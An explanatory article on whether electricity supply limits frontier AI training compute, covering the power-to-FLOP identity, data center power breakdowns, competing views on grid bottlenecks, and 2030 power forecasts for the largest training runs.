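# Electricity supply as a limit on frontier AI training compute

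## How electricity sets the size of a training run

Electricity supply is one of the physical limits on how much computation developers can use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They train the most capable models, known as frontier models, in data centers full of specialised chips. The largest of these sites now each draw about a gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grids, power plants and transformers take longer to build than data centers do, so researchers, utilities and AI companies disagree about whether electricity will stop the growth of training, slow it, or only raise its cost and move it elsewhere. The dispute is largely about quantities, and a short formula connects them.

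### Training runs and clusters

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. A training run is the process that sets them. In the main stage, pre-training, software feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Each token requires about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the whole run.

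Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is now well behind the frontier, but Meta published its figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports. One Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and even at that rate a single chip would have needed about 1,200 years to train the model.

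Developers join thousands of chips into a cluster. Each chip handles a slice of the job, and all of them must exchange results before the next step can begin, so one failed chip can force the entire job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about eight a day, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because the chips exchange results constantly, it also helps to keep a run on one site, where the links between them can be short and fast. The power available at a single site therefore matters a great deal.

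Clusters have kept growing because larger runs have produced predictably better models. Before the main run, Meta's engineers trained a series of small models, each with no more than 10²² FLOP, and fitted curves to the results. From these curves they estimated that the best model for their compute would have 402 billion parameters, and they built one with 405 billion. They also forecast its score on a test of school science questions, with some help from the older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly low, although the main run used almost four thousand times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and companies can use them to get a fair idea of what a bigger run will achieve before committing money to it.

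Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Most of the growth came from bigger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found leading systems that had more than 100,000 AI chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. According to a later Epoch AI count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

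### Why power runs short and energy does not

Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in watts. Multiplying it by time gives energy, the total used, measured in watt-hours. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the public worry about AI's electricity use is about the wrong one.

Llama's cluster needed about 27 megawatts (MW, a million watts). Running at full power for the 72 days of training, it would have used about 47 gigawatt-hours. American power plants, which generated an average of 477 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, produce that much in six minutes. Even a 1 GW cluster running for 100 days uses as much energy as the country generates in five hours. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts average US electricity prices since 2000 at 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the 100 days would cost $360 million to $480 million. That is small compared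 with the cost of building the site, which is about $30 billion based on the typical figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

A developer could use less power by training for longer. A cluster a tenth the size of Llama's would have finished the same run in two years, using about the same energy. Developers don't want to do this because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely, since better training methods appear on about that timescale. Once the length of a run is fixed, the amount of compute determines how much power it needs, and that power must be delivered to one place day and night.

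The grid also has to meet demand at its peak, so utilities build plants, lines and transformers for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year. Much of that equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 GW from spare capacity if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times. That cut equals about 22 hours of average consumption, and 76 GW is enough to power more than 70 of today's largest sites.

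Training is difficult to supply with electricity because its demand can change suddenly. The chips work in sync, so they also pause together, for example while they save a copy of the model. Meta saw its demand jump or fall by tens of megawatts in an instant.

### From watts to FLOP

The relation between electricity and the size of a run is an identity. It holds by definition:

training compute = facility power × peak FLOP/s per watt of facility power × utilization × duration

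Facility power is the total power the data center draws. The second term is the chips' top speed divided by the total watts needed to run them, including cooling. Utilization is the share of that top speed that goes into useful arithmetic for the model. It is always well below 100% because chips sit idle while data moves between them; Meta achieved 38% to 43% after careful tuning. Duration is the length of the run in seconds.

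An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. With its share of the other equipment and the cooling, Epoch AI puts the total at 1,700 watts, so 16,000 of them need 27 MW. At a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, each chip yields 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt of facility power. Then:

27.2 million watts × 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt × 0.40 × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is within a few percent of Meta's own total. It is slightly high, as expected, because it assumes the cluster never stopped, while Meta reports only that useful training took up more than 90% of the time.

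A gigawatt would power about 590,000 of the same chips, which at the same utilization would perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or fifty times Llama's total. Current chips do more computing per gigawatt. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 GW of computing at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates to the computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The newest chips should beat this average, since the fleet includes older ones. Developers can also train with less precise numbers, using 8 bits instead of 16, which about doubles the speed of an H100.

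The identity also shows why attention falls on power, its first term. Raising Llama's utilization to the maximum of 100% would multiply its compute by only 2.5. Extending its run from 72 days to a full year would multiply compute by five, but that gain is available only once. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips' operations per watt improve by roughly 40% a year, far short of a fourfold annual increase. Most of the remaining growth therefore has to come from more power.

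### Where the watts go

Less than half of the electricity reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI worked out the split for a data center at full load, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, the generation after the H100. For every watt that goes to the chips, the rest of the server takes another 0.53. Equipment outside the servers adds 14% to that sum, and cooling and electrical losses add 40% on top of everything. Multiplied together, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 comes to 2.44 watts at the meter for each watt in a chip. (The H100 figures above, 1,700 watts against 700, give almost exactly the same ratio.)

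| Use | Share of facility power | In a 1 GW data center |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 41% | about 410 MW |
| Other server parts, such as ordinary processors and the links between chips | 22% | about 215 MW |
| Networking between servers and other computing equipment | 9% | about 90 MW |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | 29% | about 285 MW |

The first three rows add up to the IT power, which feeds the computing hardware. Adding the last row gives the facility power. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power, so a data center with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Operators normally quote the average PUE over a year, but the ratio at full load, or "peak PUE", matters more for electricity supply. The calculation uses a peak PUE of 1.4.

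A data center's reported power may be its IT power or its total power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists sites by IT power. The largest in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 MW, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE (the ratio of total power to IT power) of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so New Carlisle probably needs more than 1.2 GW from its suppliers. The capacity figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. An operator who lowers PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 can run about 17% more hardware on the same connection.

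### Training, experiments and inference

A company with a gigawatt of electricity may not be able to use all of it for one training run, because the same chips also handle inference (answering users' requests with a finished model) and run the experiments that come before any large run.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. These final runs made up only 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to smaller trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. The figures measure spending, not operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

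AI companies need compute for inference as well as training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and about $2 billion on inference in 2024. In 2025 the split was roughly even. Anthropic spends a larger share on research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

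A final training run can use a large share of a company's power while it lasts, even if it accounts for a small share of the year's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably between May and September 2024. At 1,700 watts per H100, the run would have drawn 70 to 170 MW. OpenAI's whole fleet grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024, so the run may have used between a fifth and a half of it. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed that a company could devote up to 80% of its AI capacity to one run at the start.

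A company's largest training run and its total compute can move in opposite directions. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI noted, while OpenAI's annual research and development spending on compute was rising from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. A company short of power can keep its largest run growing for a while by giving less compute to experiments or customers. A smaller flagship run also doesn't prove that the company ran out of electricity, since it may have chosen to use its compute elsewhere.

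### Four meanings of a power limit

People who call AI "power-limited" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

In the strictest sense, a limit is a level of training compute that no developer can exceed at any price within the period in question. Growth would stop at such a level only if power supply and chip efficiency both stalled and developers could not get around the shortage by using other sites or countries. If only power supply stalled, a developer held at 1 GW could still replace its chips every few years, and its compute would keep rising by about 40% a year at the current rate of improvement in chip efficiency.

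Growth might instead slow down because the power arrives late. If a developer's power supply grew by half each year rather than doubling, and chips kept improving at their current rate, its compute would grow 2.1-fold a year rather than 2.8-fold. If compute is on trend to grow fourfold a year, a cluster that opens a year late is a quarter of the size the trend called for by then.

Limited electricity supply may instead make growth more expensive, as developers pay for their own generators or outbid other users. The company then called xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites this as a sign that firms able to afford the chips can usually afford the power. If the price of electricity doubled, a 100-day run at 1 GW would cost less than half a billion dollars more, on a site worth $30 billion. Equipment is a larger expense. Epoch AI expected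 the infrastructure to power the chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves by 2030. Expense on that scale stops a developer only when investors are no longer willing to fund it.

Finally, growth can move to a region with spare capacity, spread across several linked sites, or go abroad. A full grid in Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the United States, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build there, but it may hardly affect the world's total training compute. Moving abroad does not solve the problem for governments that want the clusters inside their own borders.

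## The main views on whether power will cap AI

Most people in this debate accept that electricity is scarce where AI companies want it. They disagree about whether the scarcity will stall the growth of training compute, only raise its cost and delay it, or push training clusters out of the United States.

### Power will stall growth

Horton (2026) sets out the case for a stall step by step in *AI is going to run out of power*, an article for Transformer, a publication about AI. Kirsten Horton spent eight years in the UK government's energy department, working partly on policy for powering data centers.

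Horton starts with Epoch AI's projection that power demand from American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. At the same pace, they would need 500 GW by 2035, more than average US power generation in 2023.

Equipment is also a constraint. Buyers of large gas turbines now commonly wait more than five years, and high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more to arrive. These waits are a much bigger problem when demand is growing this fast. If demand rises tenfold during the wait for a turbine, buyers have to order machines for a fleet ten times the size of the existing one. On Horton's trend, the equipment for the 450 GW added between 2030 and 2035 would have to be on order by about 2030, when all the AI data centers in America would draw 50 GW.

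Developers have tried to skip the queue by generating their own power, but Horton doubts that this will work for the largest sites. The Offgrid AI white paper, for example, proposes private networks of solar panels and batteries, which factories can make quickly. Horton accepts this idea for a 100 MW data center but not for a gigawatt one, because a network that large needs high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers build to order, even if it never connects to the public grid. Developers can also use portable gas turbines, but the wait for these grows as more developers want them.

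Horton says transformer makers are reluctant to expand their factories because they remember the last boom. Power companies added more than 200 GW of plants to US grids between 2000 and 2005, and then the expected demand disappeared. By 2005 ABB, one of the world's largest transformer makers, was closing facilities and laying off 10% of the staff in that business. Its chief executive called overcapacity the industry's biggest problem. Horton thinks manufacturers are right to fear overbuilding again, although some new investment is under way.

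Horton's conclusion is milder than the title. Horton predicts a stall only if investment in energy infrastructure does not come early enough, and describes three possible futures. AI companies could start investing now, and compute would keep growing smoothly into the 2030s. The United States could decide that training more capable models is not a priority, perhaps under an international agreement to slow down. Or growth could slow "without anyone deciding it should."

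The boom of the early 2000s also gives a rough test of Horton's argument. The industry added 200 GW in five years, or 40 GW a year. Expanding AI data centers from 5 GW to 50 GW in five years would take 9 GW a year, well within that rate even with a generous allowance for spare plants. Expanding them from 50 GW to 500 GW in another five years would take 90 GW a year, more than twice the old record. Horton's argument is therefore much stronger for the 2030s than for the years before 2030.

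The demand figures are uncertain too. S&P Global reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, which worked on the projections with Epoch AI, cautioned that the evidence about growth late in the decade is not robust, because that growth would require AI investment to keep rising at a high rate. Horton's starting figure of 5 GW also looks low. Epoch AI later put the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. If even half of that was in the United States, the country already had 15 GW, and its capacity would have to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50 GW.

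Many others share Horton's view. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes as its premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Investment banks have reached similar conclusions. The title of Mills (2026), *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, comes from Jason Tofsky, who heads digital infrastructure investment banking at Goldman Sachs. Goldman expects the world's data centers to need 170% more power in 2030 than in 2025, and warns of a longer and less predictable buildout. Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to need 97 GW by 2028, with supply 70 GW short, according to Liu (2026), *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects at the data centers would reduce the gap to 33 GW.

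A shortfall like this measures projects that will open late or not at all. It is a poor guide to the size of the biggest cluster, because the developers with the most money will not be the last to get power.

Comparisons of growth rates need similar care. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites figures from the insurance broker Howden showing data center demand growing 19% a year and the grid 2%. Data centers used only about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, so 19% growth adds about 0.8% to national demand each year. A grid growing at 2% can cover that if other users' demand stays flat. Data center growth alone would outpace the grid once data centers reach about 10.5% of total demand. Liu reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that their share could be 11.8% by 2030. On these numbers, data center demand starts to outgrow the national grid around the end of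 the decade, although this will happen much sooner in particular regions.

### What industry leaders have said

Executives who buy the power have complained publicly about it, most famously Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman. AFP's *The AI revolution has a power problem* reported in November 2025 that Nadella called power the company's biggest issue, not a glut of computing. He said Microsoft might end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." He also blamed the difficulty of finishing buildings fast enough near a power supply, so some of those chips would have been idle for lack of a building.

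According to Liu, Elon Musk said early in 2026 that electricity had become the main bottleneck for American AI. Anthropic named power availability as a major business risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a developers' conference in Berlin that each quarter of delay to a 1 GW data center costs about $10 billion in revenue.

Huang is an odd person to cite for the view that power will stall AI, though. At a conference in Houston, covered in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Build-Out Will Eventually Lower Energy Costs* (2026), he predicted that demand from AI would attract so much investment in energy supply that electricity would become cheaper. The two positions are compatible, because a company can lose billions to a late power connection this year and still expect the market to fix the problem.

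These statements are good evidence that power was scarce when the executives made them, but weak evidence of a ceiling, partly because growth continued while they were complaining. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* likewise found consumption rising sharply while the bottlenecks tightened. A prospectus is even weaker evidence of a ceiling, since companies list every risk that a shareholder might later sue over.

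### Power is a price and a delay

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025), Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This can be true even if electricity isn't cheap, but only if companies can afford the power, have good reason to buy it, and can get it by paying.

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI had already examined whether AI developers could afford the power if they had to pay for every plant they needed. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts (kW) in all. A gas plant that captures its carbon emissions costs about $2,500 per kilowatt to build, so each chip needs about $4,000 of power plant. For electricity, Epoch AI doubled the plant's running costs to get a price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what data centers were paying. At that price,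 the electricity for a training run of a little under 300 days costs roughly $2,000 per chip.

| Cost per H100 | Gas plant with carbon capture | Gas plant without it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | about $4,000 | about $1,500 |
| Electricity for the run | about $2,000 | about $1,000 |
| Total as a share of the chip's price | 20% | under 10% |

Epoch AI's figure of 20% assumes carbon capture, which nobody has deployed on gas plants at scale. The same method gives less than half that figure for an ordinary gas plant. The estimate is probably also too high because it counts part of the plant's cost twice. It already includes the cost of the plant, but a power producer charging double its running costs would use some of the margin to pay for the plant.

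The share rises because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient. Epoch AI assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, while the computing a watt supports doubles every three. Over the six years to 2030, a dollar therefore buys eight times as much computing, and each unit of computing needs a quarter of the power. Each dollar spent on chips then requires twice as much power, which raises the share from 20% to 40%.

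As Epoch AI said at the time, all this holds only if developers can keep buying power at the 2024 price. They can't, at least if they need it quickly. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the AI supply chain, estimate that a power plant for a data center with no grid connection costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Counting the power used for cooling and other overhead, that is $3,600 to $4,200 per kilowatt of facility power, at least four times Epoch AI's figure of $900 for an ordinary gas plant.

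Part of the difference is spare capacity. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, which gives it over 2.1 GW of generators for 1.4 GW of computing. The engines have to power the cooling as well as the chips, and the campus needs extra engines in case some break down, since it has no grid power as backup.

Even at this price, the plant is a modest part of the cost of a site. An older estimate in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the chips for a 1 GW site at $20 billion and the building at $10 billion. A $5 billion plant would add 25% to the cost of the chips, or 17% to the cost of the whole site. Epoch AI's method puts the plant alone at 13% of the chips' cost in 2024 and 27% in 2030. The 25% figure falls within that range, although the price per kilowatt is far higher than Epoch AI assumed.

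The potential revenue can justify paying more to get power sooner. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt used to sell a model's output can bring in $100 billion a year, with more than 90% of it left after direct costs. At that rate, the power plant pays for itself in 20 days, so a developer could pay double for it and still come out ahead if the power arrived three weeks sooner.

Holbrook and colleagues' 20-day payback is a best case, and it depends on customers continuing to pay today's prices. Huang's figure of $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year, would stretch the payback to about seven weeks. Training also earns nothing until customers use the finished model. If only a third of the gigawatt served customers, roughly the share of compute spending that Anthropic reported for that purpose in the first half of 2026, the 20 days would become 60. None of these adjustments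 comes close to making the plant unaffordable.

### Where money can shorten the wait

The weak point in the cost argument is its assumption that a company willing to pay more for electricity can get it. Offering ten times the normal price doesn't help if nobody can deliver the electricity sooner.

Money helps with some power constraints. Developers can rent generators and truck compressed gas to a site until the pipeline is ready. According to Liu, developers short of turbines have begun converting engines from retired aircraft into generators, and xAI has installed eight in Mississippi. Audun Martinsen, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, says these buyers put speed first, whatever the cost or efficiency. Converted engines can get a data center running in about two years.

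Money is less effective at getting power from utilities quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that developers who want a grid connection must often post large financial guarantees, or promise to pay for new generation whether they use it or not. In many cases the utility faces no penalty for delivering late, and developers have little control over when they get connected.

Permitting can delay even companies that bypass the grid, have committed billions of dollars and have a willing supplier. Regulators in New Mexico blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to Project Jupiter, a large data center planned for Oracle. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which covers events outside a party's control, and said it would delay its payments if the site missed its 2028 opening. Holbrook and colleagues say permitting delays have also forced the project to switch hurriedly to cleaner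 fuel cells.

Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that power would probably allow training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030, a range that includes the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP expected if the trend continues. Its estimates left out any crash program of construction, because transmission lines take about ten years and often meet political opposition, and Epoch was unsure whether even very large investments could speed up grid expansion. Epoch also named power as the constraint likely to bind first. Readers have quoted that finding in support of a stall, but power could be the first constraint to bind and still allow the trend to continue until 2030.

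Epoch AI made a similar point in a study of a hypothetical government "Manhattan Project" for AI, which would need 7.4 GW to run 27 million H100-equivalents. It thought a determined government could assemble the chips much faster, but was much less confident about supplying the power, since plants above 3 GW have taken around five years to build. Still, it expected government backing to make a substantial difference.

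If factories can make only so many turbines this year, a rich developer can outbid a poorer one and get its power early, but the industry as a whole gets no more turbines. This limit matters less for frontier training than for AI in general, because the size of the largest run depends on the best-supplied developer, and a handful of companies can get power early even when hundreds cannot. An industry-wide shortage could therefore have little effect on the frontier for a while and instead mainly affect smaller developers and other users of electricity.

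In the longer run, high prices should lead to more factories, as Huang expects. The best reply to that optimism is Horton's history of the transformer industry. Manufacturers expand only if they believe demand will last, and high prices today don't prove that it will. Deposits and binding orders are more convincing because the buyer takes on part of the risk. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of such orders for on-site AI power, and the number of manufacturers with large ones has risen from 12 to 22 in a year. This looks like the early investment that Horton asks for, at least in generators. But Holbrook and colleagues also describe a new secondary market in turbines from failed projects, which may make manufacturers that remember 2005 more cautious.

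The outcome may well fall between a halt and business as usual. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers* (2026), Mark Jamison, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, expects Americans to keep demanding AI while it becomes more expensive to provide, as developers settle for worse locations and wait longer for electricity. He also expects some states to lose data centers to others because of the 2026 elections.

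### The limit is American and not global

If developers can move between states, they might also move between countries. Those who see the shortage as American argue first that there is no global shortage of electricity. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin, quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, blames local bottlenecks, because large data centers are built faster than grids are upgraded and government approvals are granted. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* also finds no shortage of energy and attributes the problem to the difficulty of connecting so many new data centers to the grid.

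The United States has plenty of fuel, and its gas production has surged since the shale revolution. On this view, the power shortage comes from delays caused by permits, grid studies and lawsuits. A country with quicker procedures or a large surplus of power can supply a developer sooner than an American utility can.

China is the usual comparison for the United States. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs and reported that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). If power were all that mattered, the largest training runs would tend to move to China, whatever the power supply in Virginia.

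American companies have had offers from other countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a pitch by the data center firm Scala for a 5 GW campus in Brazil, meant for AI work that the United States could not power. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company backed by the United Arab Emirates, to build data centers in the region. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports a warning from the US Secretary of Energy Advisory Board that some companies were considering sites abroad if the wait for power at home remained unworkable.

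Some people who hold this view care more about the location than the total. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead.

The evidence that clusters will leave the United States is weaker than the argument suggests. A pitch may not lead to construction, and a company that wants faster service from its utility has good reason to mention Brazil even if it doesn't plan to build there. Ma's account is a traveler's impression, and China's surplus power helps an American developer only if the developer can run its chips there. Mills reports that Goldman expects more than 60% of the growth in data center power through 2030 to happen in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a mass departure.

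So far much of the movement has been within the United States, where crossing a state border can bring much of the benefit expected from moving abroad, without the diplomatic complications. Liu lists Texas, West Virginia, Ohio, Utah and Pennsylvania among the states where developers are concentrating new sites, because energy is cheap and abundant there. xAI went only a few hundred meters. Its Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, just north of the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the other side, as Holbrook and colleagues describe. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to a year as temporary units without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent plant of 1.2 GW.

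Horton's argument also applies to some extent to developers who build abroad. A foreign government can grant a permit in a month, but a site in Brazil still needs transformers, and its developer may have to order them from the same manufacturers as everyone else. If the real shortage is equipment, moving abroad helps only where a country already has spare power plants and transmission lines, or has its own factories to equip new ones.

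### The facts in dispute

Most of this disagreement is over questions that evidence can at least partly settle. One is how many gigawatts the largest training runs will need. A single well-placed site could supply a few, but tens of gigawatts would run into Horton's equipment queue. Another is how long a grid connection takes, and whether a company that builds its own plant can get power much sooner. The cost argument depends heavily on the answer. Faster improvement in chips would reduce the power that any given run needs, and if developers can split a run over distant sites, they can use many small supplies instead of one enormous one. Foreign sites matter only if they can get chips, equipment and permission as well as electricity. If limited chip production, a lack of investment or local opposition stops the buildout first, electricity supply will have little effect on how large the models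 get, even if the forecasts about it are correct.

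## How much power frontier training will need

New Carlisle, in Indiana, leads Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order of the three sites is uncertain, because an error of a factor of 1.4 would put New Carlisle anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW.

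In August 2024 the largest site was a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW. Colossus 1 was the next to hold the record, followed by New Carlisle and then, in June 2026, Colossus 2 with 946 MW. Epoch AI used the six records in this period to estimate that the power capacity of the largest site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year.

The growth rate is uncertain because it is estimated from only six data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold a year. Starting from 946 MW in June 2026, the lower rate would lead to a 12 GW site four years later, and the higher rate to a 50 GW site, equal to more than a tenth of average US power generation. Extending the trend is therefore a poor way to predict 2030, and estimating what a training run in that year would need is more useful.

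### Three forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast started from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. If the trend continued, the largest run of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,300 times as much compute as Llama. Its power needs would grow much less than that. Epoch AI expected better chips to cut them by a factor of four and 8-bit numbers to halve them again, while a run three times as long would spread the work over more days. Together these make a factor of 24, and 27 MW × 5,300 ÷ 24 is about 6 GW. (In a later summary, Epoch AI gave the result as "over 5 GW".)

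*Trends in AI Supercomputers* looked at machines instead of training runs. It found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019, and that the largest in 2025, Colossus 1, needed about 300 MW. Five more doublings would bring that to between 9 and 10 GW, and the paper projects 9 GW for 2030. This method needs no assumptions about how long runs last or how efficient chips become, but it can't show how much of the machine a developer would use for one model.

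The most detailed forecast is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared with the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit energy research organisation. It rearranges the identity that links power to compute:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

The researchers estimated a range for each of the three rates on the right, repeatedly drew random values from those ranges, and calculated the growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. On this basis, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

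| Forecast | Starting point | Growth in power per year | Need in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 27 MW, for one run in 2024 | about 2.5-fold | about 6 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | about 300 MW, for one cluster in 2025 | 2-fold | 9 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | about 80 MW, for one run at the start of 2025 | 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold | 4 to 16 GW |

Epoch AI researchers contributed to all three results, so the results are less independent than they look. The results are estimates of how much power developers would want if past trends continued, not predictions that anyone will supply it. EPRI leaves open whether a 10 GW run is feasible by 2030.

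### Where the spread comes from

The top of EPRI's range is four times the bottom, and most of the spread comes from one assumption. In the forecast, compute grows 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. Energy efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year, and training runs get 10% to 20% longer each year. The higher efficiency figure includes a switch to 8-bit training.

The middle values of all three ranges give an estimate of about 9 GW for a training run in 2030. Varying only the growth in compute gives estimates from 4 to 19 GW, varying only efficiency gives 6 to 13 GW, and varying only the length of runs gives 7 to 11 GW. The power needed therefore depends mainly on whether developers keep quadrupling their compute.

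EPRI doubts that the power used for frontier training can keep doubling every year for long. Costs roughly double along with power, which means a thousandfold increase per decade, and EPRI expects growth to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s". At about $30 billion per gigawatt, a single 9 GW training cluster would cost $270 billion, though the owner might be able to use it for other work afterwards.

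Run length has a smaller effect, but developers can change it more easily. Recent large runs have lasted around 100 days, and if they lengthen by 15% a year, they will reach 200 days by 2030. They had been lengthening by 26% a year or more, a rate that would have taken them to 400 days in about six years. EPRI expects the growth to slow because a long run leaves the model out of date, and it puts the limit at 14 or 15 months. Still, a developer short of power could train for 400 days instead of 200 and halve the size of the cluster.

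Epoch AI's older forecast comes out near the low end because it assumed that the length of a training run would triple over six years. That is growth of 20% a year, the top of EPRI's range. The forecast's assumptions about chips and number formats amount to 41% a year, near the middle of EPRI's range for those.

The forecast also depends on the starting point. EPRI's trend line passes through about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, because the researchers fitted it to the five largest runs at each date and then adjusted it upward to represent the largest. But xAI trained Grok 3, which used more power than any other run known at the time, in a data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. The same growth rates applied to 150 MW would give 8 to 31 GW in 2030. Starting at 80 MW instead nearly halves the forecast, though the lower figure is defensible because Grok 3 was probably ahead of the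 trend.

A deeper problem is that the three rates affect each other. The formula treats compute growth as fixed, so if runs stop getting longer, the cluster has to grow faster to compensate. In practice, developers might accept less compute. EPRI acknowledges this and offers a more cautious projection of about 4 GW in 2030, based on power continuing to grow at its historical rate of 2.2-fold a year. That seems a better guide if power is hard to get, because the higher figures require developers to expand their clusters faster than they have so far, at a size where supplying power for each expansion is much harder.

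Epoch AI's estimates have changed little since then. In July 2026, Ostrovsky projected that a frontier training run in 2030 would need 10 GW if trends continue, and noted that the largest American power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW.

### The trend against planned sites

Large data centers take so long to build that satellite images already show some of the sites for 2028. Epoch AI has identified five expansions or new sites that would set records for power between October 2026 and May 2028. The last column below shows the power expected at each date if the ten-month doubling continues.

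| Expected date | Site | IT power | Prediction of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | about 1,270 MW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 MW | about 1,700 MW |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,676 MW | about 3,440 MW |
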